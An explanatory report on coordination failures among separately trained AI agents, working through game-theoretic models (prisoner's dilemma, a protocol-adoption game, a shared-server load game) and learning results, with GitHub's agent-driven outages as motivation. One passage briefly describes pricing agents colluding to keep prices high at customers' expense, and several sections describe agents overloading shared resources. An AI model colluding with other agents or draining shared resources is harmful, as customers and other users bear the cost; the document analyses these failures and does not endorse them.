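# Coordination failures among independently deployed learning agents, and whether commitment or move order restores efficiency

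## What is a coordination failure between agents that were trained apart?

A coordination failure occurs when agents each act sensibly on their own but all end up worse off than in another outcome they could have reached together. Fishing fleets that empty a fishery are the textbook case. AI agents, software systems that plan and act on someone's behalf, can fail in the same way. When different companies train and release them, the agents often first interact after release, on a server or a road that none of them controls.

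GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, is such a meeting place because coding agents from competing makers all work through it. In October 2025 the company began expanding its capacity tenfold, and by February 2026 it was planning for thirty times its current scale. In an April post, GitHub (2026) attributed this mainly to a sharp rise in software work done by agents. A single pull request (a proposed change to a code base) can touch a dozen subsystems, and when one of them slows down, programs send their requests again. Retrying is sensible for each agent, but the added traffic slows the service for everyone else.

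GitHub went down for 7 hours and 47 minutes on August 17, according to its report *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead*. In remarks quoted in *GitHub Outage* (2026), its chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, described this outage and an earlier one that month as capacity failures, saying that monthly commits, or saved changes, had risen from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion since April. The outages are imperfect evidence about agents, because people make commits too, GitHub can buy more machines, and it attributed its two April incidents to a merging fault and a probable botnet attack. Wikimedia, the organisation that runs Wikipedia, has a cruder version of the problem, since bots account for 35% of its page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic.

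A particular pattern of incentives can turn a busy server into a coordination failure. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, give the example of agents that share a pool of credits for calls to a software service. The pool refills once a day. Each agent does best by calling the service whenever a call helps its own task, but together they empty the pool well before the refill, and every task stalls, including those of agents that called rarely. In that example one organisation owns all the agents and could ration their calls. When the agents belong to different organisations, nobody can ration them all, and an owner who restrains its own agents mostly leaves more for the others to take.

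### The vocabulary, and three games

Game theory describes such situations with a small set of terms. A player is anyone whose choice affects the result, here usually an AI agent. An action is one of the options open to a player. A payoff is a number that expresses how well the result serves the player, or the person or company it acts for. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, with these payoffs (the row player's first):

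| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action from what it observes. If agents choose once and simultaneously, they have nothing to observe, so a policy is just an action or a lottery over actions, which game theorists call a strategy. A belief is a set of probabilities for what the other agents will do. A best response is an action that gives an agent its highest expected payoff under a given belief. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best response to any belief because it yields 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector.

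Belief matters a great deal in the protocol game. Two agents each choose between an old communication protocol, which always pays 3, and a new one, which pays 4 if both adopt it and 0 otherwise:

| | Other keeps old | Other adopts new |
|---|---|---|
| Keep old | 3, 3 | 3, 0 |
| Adopt new | 0, 3 | 4, 4 |

Suppose an agent believes the other agent will adopt the new protocol with probability p. Its expected payoff is 4p if it adopts the new protocol, and a certain 3 if it keeps the old one, so adopting is a best response only if p is at least 3/4. An agent with p = 0.7 is right to keep the old protocol, even though both agents would get a higher payoff if both switched.

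A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. The prisoner's dilemma has one, in which both players defect. The protocol game has three: both keep the old protocol, both adopt the new one, or each adopts the new one with probability 3/4.

In the shared-server game, each agent picks a load x between 0 and 12 and receives x times (12 minus the total load). The term in brackets is the value of one unit of work. It shrinks as the server fills, reaches zero at a total load of 12 and turns negative beyond that, much as the harm from timeouts and repeated requests can exceed the value of the work. Two agents with a load of 3 each receive 18. If one raises its load to 4, it receives 20 and the other receives 15, so one gains 2 and the other loses 3. At 7 each, both receive minus 14. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) uses a similar game, in which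 each agent can only request one unit or hold back, and overload penalises everyone who made a request.

Efficiency and Pareto improvement are two easily confused ways to judge outcomes. Welfare is the sum of the agents' payoffs, and an outcome is efficient if it gives the highest attainable welfare. On the shared server, the efficient total load is 6, which yields a welfare of 36 however the agents divide it. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off.

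A change can raise total welfare without being a Pareto improvement. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, by Madmon and Tennenholtz, gives an example in which two firms choose the AI agents that will bargain for them. Each picks an expensive or a cheap model, and the second firm also decides whether to add a tool that looks up market prices. In the only equilibrium, both firms pick cheap models, the second adds the tool, and each receives 3.90. Expensive models without the tool would be a Pareto improvement, giving the firms 3.91 and 4.23. The efficient outcome is cheap models without the tool, which raises total welfare from 7.80 to 8.47 but gives the second firm only 3.85, so it would refuse unless compensated. The payoffs come from cost and surplus formulas chosen for illustration, so their sizes mean little, but the example shows that a remedy can meet one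 standard, Pareto improvement or efficiency, and fail the other.

### Trained together, trained apart, still learning

The payoffs alone do not settle how agents will play. Much depends on how they came by their policies.

When one developer trains all the agents together, as with a fleet of robots for a single warehouse, each policy adjusts to the policies it will meet. If training settles where no agent could do better by changing its policy alone, the result is an equilibrium. Training together pushes the agents toward an equilibrium but does not always reach one, because an agent often cannot tell whose action caused a good or bad result.

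Independently deployed agents come from separate parties and have not trained with the agents they will meet. Many are frozen at release, so the rule that maps their inputs to actions stays fixed. Their actions can still vary with the input. For example, a frozen policy that takes recent traffic as input can respond to a busy server. Other agents keep learning after release, so their rule changes with experience.

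Equilibrium is a strong assumption for frozen agents. Each agent must respond well to its belief about the others, and that belief must also be correct. An agent that trained against copies of itself, or against simulated partners, has at best a good response to those partners. Once it is frozen, no further training will correct a mismatch between them and the agents it meets. In the protocol game, one agent may have the policy "adopt the new protocol" and the other "keep the old one". Each policy is part of some equilibrium, but the two together don't form one, and the first agent receives 0.

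Designers can ignore this problem in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that an equilibrium strategy in these games guarantees at least a certain payoff whatever the opponent does. Most other games offer no such guarantee and have many solutions that are incompatible with each other.

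In one experiment, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another copy on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. When the two models had to clear a road together, they failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. The results show that two policies can each work among agents that share them, yet block an emergency vehicle when combined. They don't measure how often real deployments will clash, because the experimenters built the conflict in.

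Agents that keep learning have a different difficulty. Each learns from the others' past behavior, but the others have since changed, partly in response to that agent. Such learning may settle at an equilibrium or cycle indefinitely. Johnson (2026) tested the effect of adaptation in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*. Seven small language models repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for only some of them, and each forecast demand from how many had used it in recent rounds. In one version, the agents always followed their forecasts. In another, each agent also had a setting, adjusted according to its rewards, for how far to follow the forecast or do the opposite. The language models themselves never changed. Adaptation made overload more common when the resource had room for fewer than half the agents, and less common when it had room for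 more than half.

That is useful evidence that learning after release changes the collective result, and that the direction of the change depends on scarcity. It doesn't measure welfare, though, because Johnson's scoring gives agents that hold back a point when the resource overloads and takes one away when it does not. With room for one agent, a single request fits and the seven agents' scores add up to minus 5, while two requests cause an overload and the scores add up to plus 3. A lower overload rate in this game can therefore go with lower total payoffs.

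Madmon and Tennenholtz take Nash equilibrium as their benchmark prediction for the owners who choose the agents. That seems more defensible than predicting it for the agents themselves, because a firm can watch what its rivals deploy and replace its own agent next quarter, which gives it some chance to correct its beliefs. Between releases, though, every deployed agent plays a policy that somebody chose earlier, for a population that may have changed.

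### Miscoordination and conflict

Hammond and colleagues classify cooperation failures by the agents' objectives. Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same objective but don't achieve the best result. Conflict occurs when their objectives differ and they reach an outcome that allows a Pareto improvement. This definition of conflict is broader than the ordinary one. It includes wars and lawsuits, as well as the depletion of a fishery where nobody meant any harm.

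The prisoner's dilemma and the shared-server game are cases of conflict in this sense. The protocol game is closer to miscoordination. In a pure case, the agents would have identical preferences over every outcome, but here an agent that keeps the old protocol receives 3 while a partner that adopts the new one alone receives 0. Hammond and colleagues also allow the term when agents share substantial interests, even if their preferences differ, and both agents here rank joint adoption first.

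Miscoordination and conflict need different remedies. If agents share an objective and can talk, one can announce what it will do and the rest can follow, since nobody gains by lying. Hammond and colleagues accordingly expect miscoordination to shrink as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, except where decisions must be very fast or communicating takes a lot of resources. They don't expect the same of conflict, which greater capability may even worsen. In the prisoner's dilemma, an announcement does little because a player who hears "I will cooperate" and believes it still does better by defecting.

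This report covers both failures wherever a shared resource produces them. Hammond and colleagues also describe collusion, in which agents cooperate when they should compete, as when pricing agents keep prices high at customers' expense. Welfare counts only the payoffs of the agents in the game, so an arrangement such as collusion can be efficient for them and bad for everyone else.

### Order and commitment

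If talk is not enough, one can change the move order or the commitments agents can make. Move order is the sequence in which agents choose, together with what each can see of earlier choices when it chooses. An observable commitment is a binding choice that one agent makes in advance and the others can see before they act. A conditional commitment is a binding promise whose content depends on what the others do or promise.

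*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that needs to cross several lanes of heavy traffic. The car in the next lane would make room, but only if the first car commits to moving on rather than staying in front of it. If the first car can't make that promise credible, the second closes the gap and the first waits.

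## When does removing bad strategies leave everyone worse off?

Whether agents need a remedy such as a binding promise depends on what they would do without one. Nash equilibrium predicts this only if their beliefs about each other are correct. A weaker assumption is that each agent plays a best response to some belief, correct or not, and expects the others to do the same. An action consistent with this assumption is called rationalizable. In *The Many Faces of Rationalizability*, Apt traces the idea to two 1984 papers, one by Douglas Bernheim and one by David Pearce. Both examined what follows when rationality is common knowledge, meaning that every player is rational, every player knows this, every player knows that every player knows it, and so on.

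### The elimination procedure

To find the rationalizable actions, one removes never-best responses again and again:

1. For each agent, remove every action that is not a best response to any belief about the others.
2. Rule out all beliefs that give weight to a removed action. Some remaining actions may now have lost the only beliefs that supported them, so remove those too.
3. Repeat the second step until a round removes nothing. Whatever is left is rationalizable.

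An exam question in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Rationalizability*, a chapter of lecture notes, makes a good example. One player picks a row and the other a column:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Middle | 2, 4 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |

Middle gives the row player more than Bottom in every column, so Bottom is removed first. The column player then faces only Top or Middle. Right gives the column player 2 against either, but a coin toss between Left and Centre gives 2.5 on average, so Right is removed next. (Right could not be removed before Bottom, because the coin toss gives only 0.5 on average against Bottom.) Without Right, Middle always gives the row player more than Top, so Top is removed. Left then gives the column player 4 and Centre only 1, so Centre is removed. The remaining outcome is Middle and Left, which gives the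 row player 2 and the column player 4. This is the highest welfare in the table, so removing bad actions need not hurt anyone.

Each round requires one more layer of knowledge. Removing Bottom requires only that the row player is rational. Removing Right requires that the column player knows this. By the last round, the column player has to know that the row player knows that the column player knows that the row player is rational.

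The removal of Right also shows how rationalizability connects to strict dominance. Neither Left nor Centre beats Right in both of the remaining rows, but an even mix of the two does. In a finite game, an action is a never-best response exactly when some other action, or some mix of actions, strictly dominates it. If a mix does better whatever the others do, it does better under every belief, so under each belief at least one action in the mix does too. The converse requires a theorem, because different alternatives might beat the action under different beliefs. The theorem guarantees that a single mix beats it whatever the others do.

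With three or more agents, the equivalence also requires allowing beliefs in which the others' actions are correlated. Suppose two agents each choose route A or route B, and a third has four options. It can bet that both choose A (which pays 8 if right), bet that both choose B (also 8), hedge (which pays 4 if the two match), or take a safe 3. Wrong bets and failed hedges pay nothing. If the third agent is sure the others will match and thinks the two routes are equally likely, hedging has an expected payoff of 4, and no other option does better. If it believes they choose independently, hedging is never a best response. The hedge's expected payoff is always the average of the two bets' expected payoffs, so hedging can be best only when those are equal. If the others choose independently, that makes its expected payoff at most 2, which is less than the safe 3.

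Apt reports that Bernheim and Pearce mainly worked with independent beliefs, and that Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel studied correlated beliefs in 1987. Correlated beliefs seem the better assumption for deployed agents, since two companies' products may run on the same model and misjudge the same situations.

### Why the order of removal does not matter

If an analyst overlooks a never-best response in one round, they can still remove it later, because later rounds only rule out beliefs and so cannot make it a best response. No order removes a rationalizable action, because each is a best response to a belief about other rationalizable actions, which also survive. Apt's *Order Independence and Rationalizability* proves along these lines that every order ends with the same result, the largest collection of actions in which each is a best response to some belief about the rest. The order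 can change the result when the analyst instead removes weakly dominated actions, those that are sometimes worse than another action and never better.

In games with infinitely many actions, different versions of the elimination procedure can give different results, and some can remove every action. In one of Apt's examples, two firms with no costs each set a price above 0 and up to 100, and the cheaper firm serves the whole market. Against a rival charging more than 50, the best price is 50. Against a rival charging 50 or less, there is no best price, because a firm can always undercut by a smaller amount. One round of removing prices that are never best therefore leaves only 50. Pearce's version of the procedure stops there, because it compares 50 only with other surviving prices. Bernheim's version compares 50 with all the original prices and removes it too, because 49 does better against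 50, so no price survives. *Pathologies of iterated strict dominance revisited*, a 2025 paper in *Economics Letters*, examines two such problems, dependence on the order of elimination and "equilibria" that appear only because elimination has removed the actions that would upset them.

The shared-server game also has infinitely many possible loads, but these problems don't arise there. Loads are chosen from a closed range and payoffs are continuous, so every belief has a best response.

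### Two agents on the shared server

An agent with load x receives x times (12 − x − y), where y is the other agent's load. This payoff peaks at x = (12 − y)/2. If the agent is unsure about y, it can put its average expectation of y into the formula, because the payoff changes with y along a straight line. The rounds then go as follows:

| Round | Surviving loads | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 to 12 | |
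| 1 | 0 to 6 | Even against a load of 0, the best response is only 6 |
| 2 | 3 to 6 | The other's load is at most 6 |
| 3 | 3 to 4.5 | The other's load is at least 3 |
| 4 | 3.75 to 4.5 | The other's load is at most 4.5 |
| 5 | 3.75 to 4.125 | The other's load is at least 3.75 |

Each round halves the range. After ten rounds it is about 0.01 wide, and the only load that survives every round is 4. Economists call this game a Cournot duopoly, in which two firms choose how much to produce. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a chapter on imperfect competition, proves the result for the general case. A game is dominance-solvable if elimination leaves each player a single action.

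When both agents choose a load of 4, each receives 4 times 4, or 16. If both chose 3, each would receive 18, but elimination removes the load of 3 in the fourth round. A load of 3 is a best response only to an expected load of 6. An agent would choose 6 only if it expected the other to leave the server empty, and it would leave the server empty only if it expected a load of 12, which no belief supports. More simply, an agent that trusts the other to hold at 3 does best at 4.5, which earns it 20.25 and leaves the other with 13.5. This assumes simultaneous choice, since an agent that moved first would pick a higher load.

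The loss is modest, 4 out of a possible 36, but the reasoning that leads to it requires each agent to be confident about the other's payoffs as well as its rationality. *Rationalizability* shows how much this can matter with a game in which each player guesses a number from 0 to 100, aiming for two-thirds of the average. Elimination leaves only 0. But if a tenth of the players instead want to be as far from the average as possible, they name 100, everyone else's only surviving guess is about 16.7, and the average rises to 25. In a two-player game from the same chapter, a one-in-a-thousand chance of slips changes which of one player's actions survives. Companies that deploy agents separately will often be wrong about each other's objectives by more than that.

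### Three agents on the same server

With a third agent, elimination stops after one round. That round again removes every load above 6. The second round removes nothing, because any load x between 0 and 6 is a best response to the belief that both other agents will choose 6 − x. For example, if both others choose 6, they fill the server, and the best response is 0.

There is still only one Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's load is 3, half of what the other two leave free. The total load is 9, a unit of work is worth 3, and each agent receives 9, for a welfare of 27. The optimum is still 36, for instance with loads of 2 each. Both outcomes survive elimination, and so does the one in which all three agents choose 6. The total load is then 18, each unit of work is worth minus 6, and welfare is minus 108. (In the usual economic version, the price cannot fall below zero, so the firms would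 earn nothing.) Each agent chooses 6 because it holds the defensible belief that the other two will choose a load of 0.

| | Load per agent | Payoff per agent | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, only surviving outcome | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| Two agents, optimum | 3 | 18 | 36 |
| Three agents, equilibrium | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Three agents, optimum | 2 | 12 | 36 |
| Three agents, worst surviving outcome | 6 | −36 | −108 |

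Increasing capacity in proportion to the number of agents does not fix this by itself, because each agent's highest surviving load rises too, and any two agents can still fill the server. Börgers and Janssen (1995), in *On the Dominance Solvability of Large Cournot Games*, credit Bernheim with discovering that, with enough firms in a market of fixed size, every quantity up to the monopoly level survives. They then study markets in which demand grows with the number of firms and each firm's cost per extra unit rises as it produces more. Suppose that in each period, every firm produces what would have been best at the previous period's price. A large market of this sort leaves a single outcome exactly when this process settles down from any starting point. Steeply rising costs help because they keep each firm from reacting strongly to a good price. An operator could perhaps get a similar effect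 by charging each agent more per request as its own load grows.

### A bad outcome, or no particular outcome

Eliminating bad strategies can leave every agent worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, one round of elimination removes cooperation for both players, leaving each with a payoff of 1 when both could have had 2. The same thing happens in the shared server game with two agents, but over more rounds. Better reasoning and better information about the other agent don't help in these games, because they lead each agent more surely to the bad outcome. Two agents that had each learned to put a load of 3 on the server, and reasoned no further, would do better.

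In the protocol game, elimination removes no actions, because each one is a best response to some belief about what the other agent will do. All four combinations of actions survive, including the mismatch with payoffs of 3 and 0. The only obstacle to the good outcome is that the agents have no reason to expect it.

With three agents on the server, every outcome from the optimum to disaster is still possible after elimination. Even if something guided the agents to the equilibrium, they would get 27 out of a possible 36.

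Elimination rarely leaves a unique survivor in games without special structure. *Dominance Solvability in Random Games* (2021) calculates how often it does so when payoffs are random. With two players and two actions each, the chance is 3/4, because each player has an even chance of having a dominant action and elimination needs only one of them to have one. The chance approaches zero as the number of actions grows, even if it grows for only one player. In the games that elimination does solve, the number of rounds needed rises quickly with the number of actions. When one player has many more actions than the other, elimination rarely solves the game, but it still rules out a sizeable share of the actions.

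These results are a poor guide to actual servers and roads, where payoffs are highly structured. The two-agent server, for example, is solvable even with infinitely many possible loads, because an agent's best response moves by only half as much as the other's load. Still, the results are a reason to check the payoffs before assuming that clever agents will reach one predictable outcome.

### How a little doubt selects the worse protocol

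So far, the agents in the protocol game have known each protocol's payoffs exactly. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) shows that the analysis changes if they are slightly unsure of them. In a global game, the payoffs are drawn at random from a range of possible games, and each player observes them with a small private error.

Suppose the old protocol yields an unknown payoff v instead of a known 3. At first, the agents consider all values of v in a wide range, from below 0 to above 4, equally likely. Each agent then gets its own estimate of v, accurate to within 0.1, perhaps from a short trial run.

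An agent with an estimate above 4 keeps the old protocol whatever it expects the other agent to do, since the new one is never worth more than 4. If an agent's estimate is just below 4, the other agent's estimate is about as likely to be higher as lower, so there is roughly an even chance that it is above 4 and that the other agent will keep the old protocol. Adopting the new protocol is therefore worth at most about 2, while keeping the old one is worth almost 4. So the agent just below 4 also keeps the old protocol, which slightly lowers the boundary above which every agent does so. Repeating the argument lowers the boundary until it reaches 2, where the two protocols are worth the same. A mirror-image argument starts with agents whose estimates are below 0, who always adopt the new protocol, and raises the boundary for adopting it to 2.

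Only one rule survives elimination, under which an agent keeps the old protocol if its estimate of v is above 2 and adopts the new one if it is below. If v is 3, both agents have estimates between 2.9 and 3.1, so both keep the old protocol and receive 3 each, although they could have received 4 each. Elimination now rules out the better outcome, which it left possible in the earlier version of the protocol game.

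An error of 0.1 destroys common knowledge, even though it is far too small to change either agent's view of which outcome is better. An agent with an estimate of 3 is certain that v is below 4 and that the other agent is certain of this too. But the other agent's estimate might be 3.2, an agent with an estimate of 3.2 must allow for the other's being 3.4, and half a dozen such steps reach an estimate at which an agent would never switch.

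The rule picks out what John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called the risk-dominant equilibrium. *Global Games*, a set of lecture slides by Yildiz, explains that in a symmetric game with two players and two actions, this is the equilibrium whose action is a best response to a fifty-fifty belief about what the other player will do. In the original protocol game, an agent with that belief has an expected payoff of 2 (half of 4) from adopting the new protocol and 3 from keeping the old one, so keeping the old protocol is risk-dominant. Multiplying the two agents' losses from deviating alone gives the same answer, because the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. Each agent would lose 1 by deviating from joint adoption and 3 by deviating when both keep the old protocol, so the products are 1 and 9.

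Adding agents can make it harder to coordinate on the new protocol. In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (1993), van Damme and Carlsson extend the argument to any number of players choosing between a safe action and one that pays more as others join in. An agent at the boundary should regard every number of adopters among the others, from none to all, as equally likely. If the new protocol works only when all n agents adopt it, its expected payoff at the boundary is 4/n. Ten agents would then stay with the old protocol whenever it paid more than 0.4. If the payoff instead rises in proportion to the share of the others that adopt, the boundary stays at 2 for any number of agents.

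In *Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2000) apply the same reasoning to bank runs and currency crises, in which people withdraw their money because others might, even though everyone would be better off if no one did.

How far this argument carries over to software depends on what the agents are unsure about, because it requires them to misjudge a common value. Agents with noisy measurements of the same protocol are closer to this condition than agents whose owners have unrelated compatibility problems. The latter seem to fit another case that Van Damme and Carlsson describe, in which each player independently has a small chance of a private reason to play safe. In the protocol game, if each agent had a probability e of being unable to switch, adopting would give the others an expected payoff of 4(1 − e), and joint adoption would remain an equilibrium for them as long as e was at most 1/4.

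Yildiz shows that if the agents' shared starting information becomes precise along with their private estimates, the boundary can end up anywhere between the two extremes, depending on the value they all expected at the start. Agents that had expected a much lower payoff from the old protocol could then adopt the new one even when v turns out to be 3. In games with more players and actions, *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (2003) proves that elimination still leaves a single outcome as the errors vanish, provided that a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the others. That outcome may depend on fine details of the errors.

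Smaller errors also mean that it takes more rounds of reasoning to get from 4 down to 2, and few deployed agents will work through dozens of them. They may not need to, because Morris and Shin point out that an agent makes the same choice if it treats every share of adopters among the others as equally likely and responds to that belief. An agent with no information about the strangers it will meet could easily start from this belief, and it would then keep the old protocol without eliminating any strategies. Whether learning leads agents to the surviving actions is a separate question.

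## Do learned policies end up among the strategies that survive?

Eliminating strategies by reasoning requires a payoff table, which learning agents rarely have. They try actions, see what they receive and shift toward whatever did better. For many learning rules, this leads to the same actions that survive elimination, if everyone keeps learning for long enough.

Milgrom and Roberts (1991), in *Adaptive and sophisticated learning in normal form games*, proved that if all agents learn adaptively, play ends up among the actions that survive repeated removal of strictly dominated ones. Learning is adaptive in their sense if an agent eventually drops any action that does clearly worse than some alternative against everything the others have played recently. Agents therefore first drop the strictly dominated actions, which do worse than some alternative whatever the others do. Once these disappear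 from recent play, other actions become dominated and are dropped in turn. The agents don't need to know each other's payoffs or believe that the others are rational, but each must be able to work out what its own unused actions would have earned.

On the two-agent shared server, suppose each agent plays the best response to the other's last load. If both start at 0, they move to 6, then 3, 4.5, 3.75 and so on toward 4, which is the same path that elimination takes. With three agents the same rule never settles. If all three start at a load of 2, each sees 4 units in use by the others and moves to 4. Each then sees 8 and goes back to 2. Welfare alternates between 36 and 0. All these loads survive elimination, so the theorem holds, but it doesn't help much. (If the agents respond to the average of all past loads instead of the last one, they do settle, at the equilibrium load of 3.)

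Hofbauer and Weibull (1996), in *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, studied populations in which successful actions spread. In the best-known model, the replicator dynamics, an action's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. If one action pays at least 1 more than another whatever everyone else does, the ratio of the worse action's share to the better one's shrinks exponentially. Hofbauer and Weibull's general condition, convex monotonicity, requires that whenever a mix of actions pays more than a single action, the actions in the mix also grow faster on average. This condition is sufficient to eliminate strictly dominated actions if every action is in use at the start, since an action that nobody plays cannot spread. It is also essentially necessary, because if growth rates depend on current payoffs and violate it, a dominated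 action can survive in some games.

The result for iteratively dominated actions has an important limitation. As Wang, Kong and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games*, it gives no guarantee about how long those actions take to disappear.

### What low regret rules out

Computer scientists often design learning algorithms to keep regret low. External regret is the average payoff an agent would have received by always playing the best single action, minus the average payoff it did receive, holding the other agents' past actions fixed. A no-regret algorithm brings this difference to zero or below in the long run. Swap regret, a stricter measure, compares the agent's payoff with what it would have received by replacing each action with another throughout, for example playing B whenever it played A, and D whenever it played C.

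Each measure of regret has a matching kind of equilibrium. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of actions from which no agent would gain, on average, by switching to one fixed action. In a correlated equilibrium, no agent would gain on average by switching even after learning which action the distribution assigns to it. A traffic light is the usual example, because a driver who sees red does best to stop if the others obey their signals. A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the agents' choices are independent. If every agent's external regret vanishes, the record of their joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, and if every agent's swap regret vanishes, it approaches the set of correlated equilibria.

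External regret is a weak test because agents can pass it while playing only strictly dominated actions. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012) describe such a game in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*. Suppose two agents each receive 1 if they choose the same protocol, A or B, and 0 if they don't. Each protocol also has a wasteful version that works just as well but reduces its user's payoff by 0.2. Both agents use wasteful A in odd rounds and wasteful B in even rounds, so each receives 0.8 per round. If one of them had played plain A throughout, it would have matched the other only half the time and averaged 0.5. Its external regret is therefore −0.3 per round, although it could have gained 0.2 in every round by using the plain version of the same protocol.

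The mistake produces positive swap regret, because replacing wasteful A with A and wasteful B with B would have gained 0.2 per round. More generally, an exact correlated equilibrium uses only rationalizable actions.

Some no-regret algorithms, such as regret matching, avoid dominated actions. Regret matching plays each action with a probability proportional to the agent's regret for not having played it more. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that when the largest regret is small, any action with positive regret is close to a best response to the other agent's average play. As regret vanishes, the agent therefore plays only near-best responses, and dominated actions disappear. If eliminating dominated actions leaves a single outcome, average play converges to it. They prove this for two agents and leave the case of more agents open.

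*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem also occurs in congestion games, the standard models of traffic on roads and networks. In its example, two agents choose between two roads, and each agent's loss equals the number of agents on its road. Each agent can also add a useless extra that increases its loss by, say, 0.4. The agents take different roads, swap every round, and always add the extra, so each loses 1.4 per round. An agent that stayed on one road without the extra would share it half the time and lose 1.5 on average, so external regret is again negative.

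To turn this into a learning algorithm, Piliouras and colleagues give each agent a private schedule of actions and the losses it should observe. The agent follows the schedule while the losses match. At the first mismatch, it switches permanently to a standard no-regret algorithm, so its average regret vanishes against any opponent. When two agents with matching schedules meet, both play a dominated action in every round, yet any positive average regret shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T rounds, the best possible rate.

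Piliouras and colleagues describe these algorithms as adversarially selected, and that limits what one should conclude. Somebody has to write matching schedules into both agents beforehand, which is exactly what independently deployed agents lack. The game itself is less contrived, because 1.4 is comfortably below 1.5 and small changes to the costs leave the example intact. So a no-regret guarantee alone cannot exclude dominated play, but this is no evidence that ordinary learners drift into it. Dominated play isn't always the most wasteful kind either. Two agents that each chose a road by coin toss would be in a Nash equilibrium and would pay 1.5. (How much welfare no-regret play can lose overall is a separate matter.)

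Some equilibrium concepts are stricter than coarse correlated equilibrium but weaker than correlated equilibrium, and learners based on gradient descent reach them automatically. Piliouras and colleagues show that one of these, proximal correlated equilibrium, still allows dominated actions. In their example, two agents match on action A 40% of the time, on C 40% of the time, and on an inferior copy of A, worth 0.2 less, the remaining 20%. An agent would gain by replacing the copy with A, but the equilibrium conditions don't cover that change alone. They cover changes such as swapping A and its copy in both directions, which on average gains 0.04 from replacing the copy and loses 0.08 from replacing A.

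Play can remain chaotic even when swap regret vanishes. Piliouras and colleagues construct games with six agents and two actions each in which agents following the replicator dynamics play chaotically, so tiny differences in their starting points grow until their path is unpredictable. Their average swap regret still vanishes at the 1/T rate, and each agent's average strategy converges to a Nash equilibrium. The chaos requires the agents to start as three pairs of exact copies, a condition that almost no starting points meet. In simulations, slightly different starts led to cycles instead, and which cycle depended on the details of the start. The equilibrium in these games uses every action, so no action is eliminated, and the agents play only surviving strategies even when their behavior is unpredictable.

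### How long elimination takes

Wu, Xu and Yao (2022), in *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination*, looked at learners that do reach the surviving actions eventually, and asked how many rounds they need. Their test case is a family of games they call "diamond in the rough". Each agent has K actions, numbered from worst to best. An action pays its own number unless the agent has got too far ahead of its partner, in which case it pays a penalty. The row agent may be one step ahead, and the column agent may not be ahead at all. With three actions and a penalty of 10, the payoffs are:

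| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 1 | 1, −10 | 1, −10 |
| Row 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, −10 |
| Row 3 | −10, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 3 |

Row 2 always beats Row 1. Once Row 1 is eliminated, Column 2 beats Column 1, then Row 3 beats Row 2, and then Column 3 beats Column 2. The only surviving outcome is the best one for both agents. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, where elimination hurts the agents, they do worse here if they fail to complete it.

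Wu and colleagues prove that dual averaging, a large family of standard no-regret algorithms, needs a number of rounds exponential in the number of actions, K. These algorithms keep a running score for each action and favour the actions with the highest scores. If the penalty is at least 3K² and the learning rate never rises, there is at least a one-in-four chance that one of the agents gives its best action zero probability throughout the first 3^(K−2) rounds, which is about 387 million rounds with 20 actions. This holds even if the agents see the payoff every action would have given.

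The slowdown comes from the accumulated history. While the partner lags behind, a middling action looks very good and builds up a large lead. When the partner moves up and a better action becomes safe, it has to make up that whole lead, which takes a number of rounds proportional to the time already elapsed. Each layer of elimination therefore multiplies the total time by a constant. This is a worst case in a game designed to be hard, but the slowdown also appeared in experiments with a smaller penalty. With 20 actions and a penalty of 40, the standard algorithms completed only five or six of the 38 rounds of elimination in 100 million rounds of play.

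Low swap regret doesn't solve the problem either, because learners only reach an approximate correlated equilibrium. Wu and colleagues consider an example with ten actions, a penalty of 10 and one of the fastest known swap-regret algorithms. After 10 trillion rounds, the agents are guaranteed to be within a billionth of a correlated equilibrium, but they may never have played the best outcome and may be receiving at most half its welfare. Roughly, if the row agent plays its lowest action once in a billion rounds, that risk justifies the column agent playing its own lowest action ten times in a billion, which justifies the row agent playing its second action a hundred times in a billion. After nine such steps the frequencies add up to one, and neither agent has got past its fifth action.

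Wu and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm that shrinks every action's old score a little in each round, so recent payoffs count for more. If all the agents use it, the number of rounds needed to reach the surviving strategies grows only polynomially with the size of the game. That all of them will use it is a strong assumption when the agents come from separate companies.

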